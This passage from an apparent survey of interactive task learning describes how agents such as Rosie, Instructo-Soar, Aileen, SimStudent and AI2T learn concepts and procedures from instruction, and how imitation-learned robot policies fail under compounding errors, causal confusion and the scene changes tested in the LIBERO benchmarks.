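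On average, the number of words falls gradually along the teaching order. Kirk and Laird attribute this to the growing chance that a related game has already been taught, a simpler explanation than Rosie getting better at learning. Suppose a game has one relative among the other 39. When the game is taught fourteenth, 13 others come before it, so the relative is among them in 13/39, or a third, of the orders. Each order then contains one sudden drop, and averaging over 1,000 orders turns these drops into a gradual decline.

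A further test used groups of three games. Savings were large within groups of similar games, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, Three Men's Morris and Nine Holes, but almost disappeared in a mixed group made up of one game from each of the other groups. General practice at being taught would have helped in the mixed group too, so the savings probably came from shared concepts.

Earlier lessons also slowed Rosie slightly. In 2016, the time it needed to process the lessons for Frogs and Toads rose from 1,000 to 1,104 milliseconds as other knowledge built up, an increase a teacher would hardly notice.

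The word counts are weaker evidence than they look because the scripts skipped concepts that Rosie already had, so the fall in words follows almost directly from the overlap between the games. Rosie could, however, have misapplied the definitions it reused. A meaning of "clear" learned in one game had to produce the right legal moves in another, whichever game came first. In 2019, Rosie learned the game correctly in all 40,000 cases (40 games in 1,000 orders), so reuse was very reliable under these conditions.

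The conditions were favourable, though. For the 2019 test, Kirk and Laird wrote the instructions so that no term had two meanings, and they made the descriptions and simulated boards as similar as possible. In both Tic-Tac-Toe and Three Men's Morris, for instance, Rosie's blocks are red and "captured" means "below a red block". Rosie also had built-in tests for labels such as "card", "pawn" and "bank", as well as for colours, counts and spatial relations. In 2016, the scripts supplied each board position as ready-made symbols, so a camera error could not spoil a lesson.

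Designers don't have to build in all of these tests. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2012) describes a related agent that learned colour, size and shape words from objects on a table. For "red", it compared an object's average colour with the colours of examples the teacher had named. But if such an agent mistakes an orange block for a red one, it will also get "captured" wrong, along with every goal that uses it. The experiments with random teaching orders did not cover such errors.

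### When a word has two meanings

Earlier lessons could do harm mainly by giving a word more than one meaning, and keeping one meaning per word removed this problem. For example, Rosie learns in Blocks World that a location is clear if it is not below anything, and in KenKen that a location is clear if it is unmarked. When the next game uses "clear", either meaning could be right.

When a sentence contains ambiguous words, Rosie builds a separate tree for every combination of their stored meanings. Three ambiguous words with two meanings each give 2³ = 8 trees. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous words, but Kirk and Laird report that a sentence rarely has more than three. Rosie tries all the trees on the teacher's example and, if only one fits, adopts it without asking the teacher.

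If several trees fit, Rosie compares how many goals or actions each one yields. In Frogs and Toads, the teacher explains that a toad can move onto a clear location directly to its left. If "clear" means "unmarked", an occupied location counts as clear, and Rosie finds two possible moves. If it means "not below anything", Rosie finds only one. Rosie asks whether the teacher sees two actions or one, and uses the answer to choose the meaning.

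When the trees agree on the number of actions, Rosie counts something lower in the trees. For example, when a toad jumps over a frog, both meanings of "clear" allow the same single move, because the frog's position determines where the toad can land. But the wrong meaning could allow a jump onto an occupied location later in the game, so Rosie asks whether there are one or five clear locations.

If the counts are all the same, Rosie asks the teacher to set up another example. Suppose Rosie has learned from earlier games that "captured" can mean either red or blue squares, and a Tic-Tac-Toe position contains a finished line for each player. Rosie finds one winning line under either meaning, so the counts are equal. A new position with only Rosie's own line would show which meaning applies.

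As with the three red cubes, a single example here fits more than one concept. Rosie's questions are easy to answer because the teacher only has to count things on the board and doesn't need to know which definitions are in memory. But counting can miss the difference between two meanings if they pick out different squares but the same number of them. A dialogue from 2016 includes a more direct question: "Does 'clear' mean that it is not below a block?" In 2019, Kirk and Laird listed direct questions about learned meanings among the strategies they still planned to explore.

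A word with only one stored meaning may be riskier, because under the published procedure Rosie stops looking for definitions once the ones it has fit the example. This could cause the mix-up over "captured" when Rosie switches from red to blue. If the teacher's example contains a finished red line as well as a blue one, the old definition fits and Rosie has no reason to ask. With only blue blocks on the board, the old definition would fail and Rosie would look for a new one. Whether Rosie avoids negative transfer therefore depends on how carefully the teacher sets up the board.

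The evidence for these methods is three case studies: the two Frogs and Toads moves and the Tic-Tac-Toe position. Kirk and Laird did not run them in random orders because they could not predict which questions a script would have to answer. The cases show that each method can work, but not how often it does or whether reusing old definitions still saves words once the extra questions are counted.

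### Explaining why an instruction works

Rosie's definitions are general because the teacher states them in general terms. Instructo-Soar, the agent Huffman and Laird described in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995), instead gets a specific instruction and works out for itself which details matter.

They illustrate the problem with a robot that has to block open an office door. The teacher tells it to pick up a red block and drop it by the door. A robot that memorised this instruction would look for a red block every time, but any object heavy enough to hold the door, say over five pounds, would do. The rule should therefore not require the object to be red or a block, and should instead include a minimum weight, which the teacher didn't mention.

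Instructo-Soar finds such conditions by simulating the instructed step, using its knowledge of its actions' effects, and checking whether the step leads to the goal. It then keeps only the facts that success depended on. Researchers call this explanation-based learning. An agent with the right causal knowledge can rule out colour from one example, whereas a learner that relied on the size principle would need more.

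The agent's main lesson, in a simulated room with tables and blocks, is how to pick up a red block. The teacher gives a series of small commands, starting with "Move to the yellow table". The agent doesn't yet know what "pick up" is meant to achieve, so it can't explain the commands and memorises them instead. When the teacher says the job is finished, the agent is holding the block, the block and gripper are raised, and the agent is standing at a table. It guesses that every change is part of the goal, and the teacher can tell it that standing at a table is not. Once the goal is settled, the agent goes back over the commands and explains each one. "Move to the yellow table" becomes a rule to move, with an open gripper, to whichever table holds the small object it wants. The agent can then pick up a green block without further teaching.

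To test what happens when causal knowledge is missing, Huffman and Laird also removed the agent's knowledge of side effects, such as the fact that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The agent could no longer explain the commands, so it guessed the conditions from the objects involved. The rule it learned for moving to the table was undergeneralised because it applied only to blocks, and overgeneralised because it left out the requirement that the object be small.

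Such an agent also benefits from hearing a teacher's reasons. If the teacher says never to grasp green blocks and adds only "Trust me", the agent learns to avoid green blocks. If the teacher explains that green blocks are explosive, the agent connects this with what it already knows about touching explosives. When it later hears that blue blocks are explosive, it avoids those too without being told to.

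How the teacher divides up a task affects how quickly the agent generalises it. In one version, the agent explains a single step each time it repeats the task, working backwards from the end, because at first only the last step has a known link to the goal. A flat list of *N* steps therefore takes *N* repetitions. If the teacher splits the task evenly into *H* levels of subtasks, the agent can generalise several subtasks during the same repetition and needs about

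*H* × *N*^(1/*H*)

repetitions. For nine steps in two levels, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 instead of 9. Huffman and Laird measured nine repetitions for a flat nine-step lesson on moving one block to the left of another, and six for a less regular hierarchical version.

*A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) applied the same approach to a tabletop robot, tested in simulation. After one lesson in moving an object to a location, the robot could do the task for all 16 combinations of object and location. If the teacher had it put a cylinder in the pantry on the way to the garbage, the robot left the detour out of the learned task because the goal did not depend on it. The robot could also use "move" in new puzzles. For the Eight Puzzle, the teacher only had to add conditions, such as that the target location must be empty.

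The quality of an explanation depends on the knowledge used to build it. Instructo-Soar can't recover from a false belief, and it can't learn a general rule first and an exception later. For example, a teacher who has forbidden red blocks can't later allow the ones with safety signs. The agent therefore asks the teacher to confirm most of its guesses before storing them, which uses up some of the time saved by learning from one example.

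### Finding what examples share

An agent without much causal knowledge can compare examples instead. *Characterizing an Analogical Concept Memory* (Mohan, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) describes how Aileen, an agent with a simulated robot arm and a table of coloured shapes, does this. Aileen keeps a separate group of examples for each word. When a new example arrives, Aileen matches its facts to the corresponding facts in earlier examples and records how often each fact appears. Facts that appear in more than 60% of the examples count as part of the concept.

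Suppose the teacher uses "red" for a red cylinder and then for a red cube. The colour appears in both examples and gets a probability of 1, while "cylinder" and "cube" get 0.5 each and are discarded.

If the group contained three red cubes, "cube" would also have a probability of 1, and Aileen would treat it as part of the meaning of "red". One red ball would lower the probability to 3/4, still above the threshold, and a second would lower it to 3/5, just low enough to remove "cube". A learner that eliminates every concept that doesn't fit an example would have ruled out "red cubes" as the meaning after the first ball. Aileen corrects the error more slowly, but a single mistaken example has less effect on it. In practice, Aileen would be unlikely to collect three red cubes, because it stores an example only when its current definition fails.

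Mohan and colleagues tested Aileen after every lesson on five scenes that contained the concept, to check that it generalised far enough, and five that did not, to check that it didn't generalise too far. The scenes could include up to three irrelevant objects, which the lessons never had. For colours and shapes, the average score over ten runs was perfect by the fifteenth lesson on scenes with the concept, and stayed high throughout on scenes without it. The early scores on scenes without the concept mean little, because an agent that has learned nothing would also get a perfect score by never finding the concept.

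Aileen also learned four spatial relations and four versions of "move" from few examples. Its scores on spatial relations were slightly below perfect, apparently because crowded objects sometimes bumped each other out of place in the simulator. A vision system trained on 12,000 images already distinguished the colours and shapes, so learning "red" meant attaching a word to an existing category.

Compared with Rosie, Aileen can learn a concept that the teacher can't put into words, but the concepts it learns are harder to combine. It stores moving something to the left and moving something above as separate concepts. An agent that has learned "move" and "below" should be able to move a cube below a cylinder without another lesson, but Mohan and colleagues leave this to future work. They also leave open how to handle words with two meanings. Averaging the examples for both senses of "clear"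 would probably produce a concept that fits neither.

### Language models as parsers

All of these agents need input that their parsers can handle. Lawley and MacLellan (2023), in *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks From Dialog With GPT*, argue that earlier systems therefore work only for people in the laboratory who know the expected phrasing. Their system uses GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, to process the language and a conventional program to do the learning.

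The language model turns a sentence into actions with their objects, so that "pick up the pepper and put it on the counter" becomes pickUp(pepper) and put(pepper, counter), with "it" resolved to the pepper. It also decides whether an action means the same as one the system already knows. For example, it matches both "pull your hand back" and "bring it back to the original position" to the same known movement. If it finds no match, the program asks the teacher what the action means and repeats the process with the answer, much as Rosie does. Lawley and MacLellan kept this loop outside the language model because they considered such models unreliable at recursive tasks and tasks that require well-defined output.

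One author taught the system five actions in a single dialogue. The result matched the structure an earlier system had learned from more restricted language. The dialogue contains a little reuse. After the teacher explains that putting the pepper away means moving it to the cabinet, the system needs no explanation of "put away the salt".

When the system asks what it means to clean the counter, the teacher says to put away the salt. That may have been all this counter needed, but the definition would transfer badly, because it doesn't mention the counter and wouldn't help with crumbs. A goal, such as having nothing left on the counter, would have covered more cases than the procedure the teacher gave. A better parser can't fix this, because the system already understood the sentence.

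Matching by meaning may also bring back the problem of "clear". When GPT-3 matches a phrase to a known action, the program uses that action without checking with the teacher. This saves a question when the match is correct, but a wrong match goes unnoticed, and the program applies an old lesson to the new task. Rosie compares its stored meanings with an example on the board, but Lawley and MacLellan's system isn't connected to a physical or simulated environment, so it has nothing to check a match against.

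For the same reason, their evaluation shows that the system can build the right task structure from freer language, but not that a robot could carry out the task. It does not measure transfer across tasks either. Kirk and Laird compared teaching Rosie the same task early and late, whereas Aileen's tests used new scenes but did not include that comparison. Repeating it with a language model as the parser would require a stricter control than Rosie needed. A model that already associates "three in a row" with Tic-Tac-Toe could supply a meaning that the teacher never gave. Any reduction in the words needed to teach the task would then reflect the model's training as well as the earlier lessons.

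## Procedures induced from worked examples and step-by-step correction

A mathematics teacher can teach a procedure without defining it, by solving one problem and then marking a student's attempts at the next few. SimStudent, an agent that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built partly as a model of human students, learns this way. Its teacher can be a person or a tutoring program. When SimStudent has no rule for the next step, the teacher enters the step, and SimStudent induces a rule that would have produced it. SimStudent then tries its rules on later problems, and the teacher marks each step right or wrong.

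### Where, how and when

In *Integrating representation learning and skill learning in a human-like intelligent agent*, Li, Matsuda and colleagues (2014) describe a rule that SimStudent learns from the equation −3x = 6, where the correct step is to divide both sides by −3. SimStudent learns each of the rule's three parts with a different method.

The where-part identifies the information the step uses, here the two cells on the screen that contain −3x and 6. After one example, it covers only those cells. If the same step comes up elsewhere on the screen, SimStudent widens the where-part just enough to cover both places.

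The how-part computes the result. SimStudent starts with operators such as adding two numbers or getting the coefficient of a term (the number that multiplies x). It looks for the shortest sequence of operators that reproduces every correct example of the step so far. Here the sequence is to get the coefficient of the left side and divide both sides by it. Like the size principle, the preference for short sequences helps the agent choose among explanations that all fit.

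The when-part is the condition for using the rule. In this example, the left side must have no constant term (no number on its own). SimStudent builds this condition from yes-or-no tests supplied by its designers, choosing tests that pass where the step was right and fail where it was wrong. The Apprentice Learner, a later framework from the same line of research, divides its rules in the same way but typically learns the when-part as a decision tree, a branching series of tests.

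### Two rules for 3x = 6

Suppose a teacher demonstrates dividing both sides of 3x = 6 by 3. An agent could explain the 3 as the coefficient of x or as the first number on the left side. Each explanation takes one operator, so the preference for short sequences doesn't favour either. Other equations separate them:

| Equation | First number on the left | After dividing by it | Coefficient of x | After dividing by it |
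|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 6 | 3 | x = 2 | 3 | x = 2 |
| −3x = 6 | 3 | −x = 2 | −3 | x = −2 |
| −x = 5 | None | No step | −1 | x = −5 |
| 4 + 2x = 10 | 4 | 1 + x/2 = 5/2 | 2 | 2 + x = 5 |

The shallow rule loses the minus sign on −3x = 6, a mistake Li and colleagues show SimStudent making. On −x = 5, the rule has no number on the left to use, because people don't write the 1.

On 4 + 2x = 10, the coefficient rule doesn't isolate x either, because the usual first step is to subtract the 4. The fault is in the when-part, and requiring that the left side have no constant term would block both rules. But no condition could make the shallow rule produce the −1 in −x = 5. That requires a different how-part, which SimStudent learns only from correct examples. A teacher who marks "divide by 3" wrong on −3x = 6 can teach SimStudent not to apply the rule there, but has to demonstrate dividing by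 −3 to change the calculation.

Every division in the table leaves the equation true, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the mistakes. The mistaken ones are wrong because they do not leave x alone, and SimStudent starts with no description of that goal. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of a known goal among the features that make school procedures hard to learn. Instructo-Soar could check a step by simulating it, but SimStudent's operators come with no information about when they are useful or what they achieve, so it depends on the teacher's marks.

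### The operators an agent starts with

Matsuda, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Model of How Learner Errors Arise from Weak Prior Knowledge*, tested how much the choice of operators matters by training two versions of SimStudent on the same equations. One version had operators for getting a coefficient, numerator, denominator and variable name, while the other had operators for getting the first number, the first number with its sign, and the first letter.

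The problems came from the records of 71 algebra students. Matsuda and colleagues drew 12 training sets of 13 to 20 problems each, and after every training problem they tested both versions on 11 test equations. They scored each step by the share of the agent's proposed moves that were correct.

The two versions did about equally well over the first eight problems, but by the end the version with algebra operators scored 82% and the version with surface operators scored 66%. Since the lessons were identical, the 16-point difference came from the operators the designers had supplied. As with Rosie's built-in tests, a comparison with an untaught agent would not have revealed this.

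The version with surface operators reproduced up to 22 of the students' errors on the test equations, such as dividing by 3 when x was already divided by 3. The other version reproduced hardly any. Teachers are familiar with errors like these, but MacLellan, Matsuda and Koedinger report in *Toward a reflective SimStudent* that simulated learners sometimes also make generalisation errors that humans never make. A teacher who picks problems to catch the usual student mistakes could easily miss these other errors.

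In one of the 12 runs, SimStudent worked around its poor vocabulary. It had learned to divide by the first number with its sign, which went wrong on equations like x/3 = 5. It then found a new way to calculate the divisor, by dividing the left side by its first letter. For 3x this gives 3x/x = 3, so SimStudent had in effect built "coefficient" out of surface operators. The same calculation would give −1 for −x, but SimStudent might never try it there because the rule's condition requires both a number and a letter.

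Designers can also let the agent learn such features before the lessons start. Li, Matsuda and colleagues added a method to SimStudent that learns how expressions break down into parts, starting from general knowledge such as what an integer is. When SimStudent had no built-in algebra knowledge, it did much better with this method than without it, and nearly as well as the original SimStudent with hand-coded algebra knowledge. This method saves designers work, although someone still has to provide the general operators and suitable expressions to learn from.

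### The order of the problems

The agent needs negative examples to learn the when-part, and how many it gets depends partly on the order of the problems. Textbooks usually block problems, finishing one type before starting the next. *Problem Order Implications for Learning Transfer* (Li, Cohen and Koedinger, 2012) compared this with an interleaved order in fraction addition, equation solving and stoichiometry (calculating quantities in chemical reactions).

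Each subject had three types of problem, which can come in six orders. For each order, Li and colleagues made a blocked and an interleaved curriculum containing the same problems. The blocked one repeated each type, with new numbers, before moving on (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). The interleaved one went through all three types and then started again (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3).

They scored each step of the test problems as

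score = correct next steps proposed / (all correct next steps + incorrect next steps proposed).

If four next steps are correct and SimStudent proposes two of them plus a wrong one, it scores 2/(4 + 1) = 0.4. The formula penalises undergeneralisation through the missing steps and overgeneralisation through the wrong ones. The average scores after training were:

| Subject | Training problems (before the repeats) | Test problems | Blocked | Interleaved |
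|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoichiometry | 8 | 3 | 0.813 | 0.944 |
| Equation solving | 12 | 11 | 0.858 | 0.955 |
| Fraction addition | 20 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.995 |

The differences in stoichiometry and equation solving were statistically significant. In fraction addition, both scores were so close to 1 that there was little room for a difference. The tests were small, especially the stoichiometry test, which had three problems.

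Interleaving probably helps because a change of problem type leads SimStudent to try a rule where it doesn't apply, and the teacher's negative feedback then narrows the rule's when-part. In stoichiometry, SimStudent received 31.5% more negative feedback with interleaved problems than with blocked ones. In equation solving, the amount was about the same, but the feedback was sometimes more informative. For example, SimStudent learned from equations such as 3x + 2 = 8 to subtract a constant from both sides. In the blocked order, it never learned that the constant has to follow a plus sign. In the interleaved order, it also tried to subtract the constant in equations such as 6/x = 2, received negative feedback, and added the plus sign to the rule's when-part.

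Li and colleagues also suggest that blocked problems may be better for learning how to calculate a step, because an agent with limited memory would have more recent examples of the same calculation to compare. SimStudent stores every example, so their experiment could not test this.

Interleaving lowers performance during the lessons. *Model Human Learners* (2025) describes an experiment in which 79 students practised adding and multiplying fractions. Students given blocked problems did better during practice, but those given mixed problems did better on the test afterwards. A simulated learner in *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024) also made more errors in practice when the problems were interleaved. So a teacher who judges an agent by how well it does during lessons may choose the order that transfers worse.

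### Knowing when to stop

A teacher also has to decide when the agent has seen enough different problems. AI2T (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) is an agent that displays how certain it is about each step it proposes. People make tutoring software by teaching AI2T a procedure, and the resulting rules then check the work of human students.

For this purpose, an agent needs to know every correct way to solve a problem, not just one. Students who convert two fractions to a common denominator can fill in the two new numerators and two new denominators in any of 24 orders, and the software should accept all of them. Weitekamp and colleagues measured completeness, the share of situations in held-out problems where the agent proposes every correct next step and no incorrect ones. This is stricter than the score Li, Cohen and Koedinger used for SimStudent, because a step they scored 0.4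 would count as zero.

As with SimStudent, the teacher starts by demonstrating a solution. If the teacher writes 4 beneath an 8 and a 6, AI2T may find several calculations that give 4. The teacher can click on the 8 and the 6, or type a formula, to show that 4 is the last digit of their sum. AI2T therefore usually learns the where-part and the how-part after one or two examples. The teacher spends most of the remaining time on the when-part, marking every step that AI2T proposes on new problems.

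AI2T learns the when-part with a method named STAND, which keeps a large set of good conditions that fit the teacher's marks instead of choosing one. If a proposed step meets all of them, its certainty score is 100%, and if it meets none, the score is −100%. If it meets only some, the score is in between. On 1/9 + 1/3, for example, a partly trained AI2T gave 66% to the correct first step and 49% to multiplying the numerators, which would be right in a multiplication problem. Scores like these suggest that the teacher should add more addition and multiplication problems.

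AI2T has a fourth learning method, which arranges steps into tasks and subtasks. It keeps the steps in the demonstrated order until an example shows that the order can vary, so the when-parts no longer have to specify the order. In simulations with an ideal teacher, adding this method raised average completeness in column addition from 85% to 99.7% after 20 problems. The arrangement of tasks also doesn't depend on the order of the lessons, which did affect SimStudent.

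In the main user study, nine graduate students and one professional each taught AI2T to add three-digit numbers in columns, then taught a fresh copy to add and multiply fractions. Six had little programming experience. Participants stopped teaching when they believed the agent would handle any new problem correctly, and the researchers then tested it on 100 held-out problems. An untaught copy has no rules and proposes no steps, so it would score zero.

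| | Column addition | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants whose agent reached 100% completeness | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Problems taught in those cases | 9 to 13 | 14 to 21 |
| Median completeness, all participants | 100% | 99% |
| Lowest completeness | 89% | 39% |
| Median teaching time, all participants | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |

All five who succeeded with fractions had also succeeded with column addition. Three others probably stopped too early, after 10 to 16 fraction problems, and their agents scored between 89% and 99%. The remaining two made teaching mistakes that they never found and fixed, and their agents scored around 40%.

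The researchers didn't point out the certainty scores. Half the participants noticed them, and four used them to decide when to stop, treating a low score as a sign that the agent needed more problems of that kind. One said they would have stopped earlier if they hadn't seen low scores on problems they thought the agent had mastered. Of these four, three reached 100% in both subjects. The fourth knew that AI2T had recently become faster at learning, and may have expected it to need less teaching than it did. Two of the other six participants reached 100% in both subjects. This is weak evidence that the scores helped, because there were few participants and they chose for themselves whether to use the scores.

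The simulations provide better evidence about the scores. Of the steps to which STAND gave 100% certainty, 99.8% were correct in column addition and all were correct in fractions. Changes in the score were less reliable early on. More than half moved in the wrong direction during the first 60 column addition problems, and no participant in the user study taught more than 14 of these problems. Weitekamp and colleagues ran this simulation without the fourth learning method, so the version in the user study may have done better. Still, a teacher should probably wait for scores of 100% on varied problems rather than rely on rising scores.

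The researchers also helped participants by answering questions and telling them if they started to teach a procedure other than the intended one. Participants did much worse in an earlier study, which lacked the fourth learning method and had a clumsier interface. Three of ten reached 100% on an easier form of column addition, and two of eight did so on fractions. Because both the agent and the interface changed between the studies, the comparison can't separate their effects.

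### Which part explains the fast learning

Twenty problems is very few by machine learning standards. In *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025), which has the same title as their 2021 paper, Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues tried to find out why these agents need so few. They compared agents with one, two and three separate learning methods, and counted the problems each needed before its average error fell below 10%.

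| Agent | What it learns separately | Fractions | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with demonstrations | Nothing | 11,315 | 9,496 |
| Decision tree with demonstrations | Nothing | 1,944 | 7,816 |
| Decision tree with how-learning | How | 17 | 270 |
| Apprentice Learner | How, where and when | 20 | 19 |

The neural network learned by reinforcement learning. A second reinforcement learning method, which could not use demonstrations, needed 30,642 problems to master column addition and never mastered fractions. Students who used the same fractions tutor needed about 9 to 14 problems, after an adjustment that counts their earlier practice as six problems.

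In fractions, nearly all of the improvement came with how-learning. The agents without it had to choose from a fixed list of 2,702 actions, most of which were writing a particular number from 1 to 450 in a particular box. To them, writing 15 and writing 16 are unrelated actions, even if both numbers come from multiplying two denominators. An agent that stores the multiplication can produce either number after one example. Learning the where-part and the when-part separately didn't help in fractions, and the agent that did so needed slightly more problems.

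In column addition, how-learning reduced the number of problems the agent needed by a factor of about 29, and learning where separately from when reduced it by another factor of 14. The procedure repeats across columns, and an agent that learns where and when together has to relearn much of it for each column. Once the Apprentice Learner knows which boxes a step uses, it can describe everything else by its position relative to them, such as "the number below this one", so a condition learned in the units column also holds in the tens column. When Weitekamp and colleagues switched off these relative descriptions, the agent needed 38 problems instead of 19.

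Therefore, no single mechanism accounts for the fast learning in both subjects. The experiment always added how-learning first, so it doesn't show what separate where-learning and when-learning would achieve without it.

The gain from how-learning is also hard to interpret because the agents that had it received functions that the others did not. In fractions, these were addition, multiplication and a test for equality. In column addition, they included extracting the units digit and the tens digit, and each demonstration also marked which numbers the step used. Weitekamp and colleagues reply that in similar experiments, reinforcement learning agents given suitable ready-made calculations still needed thousands of attempts. This makes it unlikely that the functions alone explain the result for neural networks, but it doesn't settle how much a decision tree would gain from the same calculations.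 An agent that could choose "write the product of these two boxes" from a list, without having to induce it, would be a useful addition to the table.

### What the designers still supply

All of these agents work with neatly structured interfaces. The tutoring programs present numbers and expressions in labelled boxes, and AI2T's users received finished interfaces containing only text boxes and buttons. A few arithmetic functions were enough for both subjects they taught, but many other subjects would need functions that someone has to write. If a step needs an operation that the agent can't find in its library or build from the functions there, more demonstrations won't help. AI2T as tested also can't read word problems or diagrams. Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger suggest using language models to write missing functions and to turn text and images into a form that AI2T can use, but they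 did not test either idea.

The measured transfer is also fairly near, because the held-out problems used new numbers but required the same procedures. AI2T's column addition was limited to pairs of three-digit numbers. Adding numbers of any length would require tasks that can contain copies of themselves, which AI2T could not yet learn. Users also started each subject with a blank agent, so the study could not measure whether teaching column addition first would have saved work on fractions, the kind of saving that Kirk and Laird measured with Rosie.

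## Policies learned from demonstration

SimStudent and AI2T learn procedures made of separate steps. Driving a car or guiding a robot arm is harder to divide into steps. A driver makes small adjustments many times a second and could hardly state the rule behind most of them. It is easier to record the driver's actions and train a policy to imitate them. A policy is a rule or network that maps an agent's observations to its actions.

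The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Each recorded moment gives a pair, the situation *s* and the demonstrator's action *a*. Training then adjusts the policy's weights θ to make its own actions π_θ(*s*) as close as possible to the recorded ones:

θ* = arg min Σ ‖*a* − π_θ(*s*)‖

If the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees and the policy would have turned it by 7, that moment adds 3 to the policy's total error. This total doesn't account for the goal of the task or the consequences of an action. A policy can therefore match nearly every recorded action and still fail when it has control, or become good at reaching a goal the teacher never had.

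### Errors that compound

If the driver always stays in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of getting back from the edge of the road. A cloned policy that steers slightly wrong moves slightly off centre, where it had fewer examples to learn from, so it is likely to steer worse and drift further.

In the worst case it never recovers. Say the policy has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step in situations like the recorded ones, and that every step after the first mistake is wrong too. A mistake at the first of *T* steps spoils all *T*, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

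ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the errors. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell (2011) propose an interactive remedy for this quadratic growth called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation").

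DAgger first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it act. The demonstrator then labels the situations the policy reached with the action they would have taken. DAgger retrains the policy on the old and new data together and repeats the cycle, so the data gradually come to cover the policy's own mistakes. If the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with limited further error, the total error grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

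Ross and his co-authors compared behavioural cloning with DAgger in a racing game. Behavioural cloning did not improve as they added more of the demonstrator's laps, because the laps were very similar and showed little about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the car stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. Labelling is hard for the teacher, though, who has to judge how far they would have turned the wheel while the policy is driving.

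Robot developers can also reduce compounding error without involving the teacher. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that predicting a "chunk" of several future actions at once does this, and that most recent models for robot arms use the method. In a task of 200 steps, a policy that commits to ten actions at a time makes only 20 decisions, but it can't react to anything that happens partway through a chunk.

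### Cues that accompany the right action

A policy can fail even in familiar situations if it has learned to rely on the wrong cue. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the dashboard, the policy can predict most of the braking from the light, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. When the policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy may never start braking.

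This policy would do well on held-out recordings of the same driver, perhaps better than one that has to find pedestrians in the picture. More recordings wouldn't help, because the light accompanies the braking in all of them.

De Haan and his co-authors trained a policy that could work with any subset of its inputs, then searched for the right subset. They could ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions, or let the candidate policies act and compare their scores. In tests on simulated control tasks and Atari games, this produced better policies than plain cloning. Rosie's questions about "clear" work on the same principle. DAgger can also break the link between the light and braking, because the demonstrator will label some situations "brake" while the light is off.

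Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on long histories of observations can also learn to rely on details that do not cause the correct action. This is one reason most robot models use only the current observation.

### Robot models in changed scenes

A household robot has to connect words and images with movements. To build a vision-language-action model that can do this, developers take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot demonstrations. One might hope that a model that already recognises bottles would not need to rely on where the bottle usually stands.

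Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects have moved by amounts too small to see. LIBERO scores therefore mainly measure how well a model remembers its training tasks.

Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the goals and the surroundings. Scores that had been above 90% fell to zero in some settings. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used models, failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 units (in the simulator's coordinates) from its usual place. A newer model, π0.5, sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks, it succeeded in 38% of attempts after the objects changed position, while the other two always failed.

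In these failures, the arm appears to repeat memorized movements. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mostly memorise sequences of actions. The models must still use the camera images, because Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that success dropped almost to zero when all the images were black. The models may use the images mainly to recognise which demonstration applies, which would explain both results.

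Fei and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,030 test tasks with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for all seven together and for four of them separately; the other three are lighting, background and image noise. The last two rows come from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a model of the same name that learns both to act and to predict how the scene will change.

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved | All seven changes |
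|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 55.6% | 21.7% | 81.0% | 68.7% | 67.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% | 58.4% | 87.8% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with a different training recipe. It scores slightly higher than π0.5 on unmodified tasks, but does much worse when the robot starts in another pose. The ordinary LIBERO score does not reflect this weakness.

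Fei and colleagues also distinguished between adding objects to the scene and moving the target object. Several models did only slightly worse with extra objects, but much worse when the target moved. They seem to have learned which objects to ignore without learning to find the target. Changes also interacted in tests of OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded less often under two changes at once than their separate effects would predict.

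### Do the models follow instructions?

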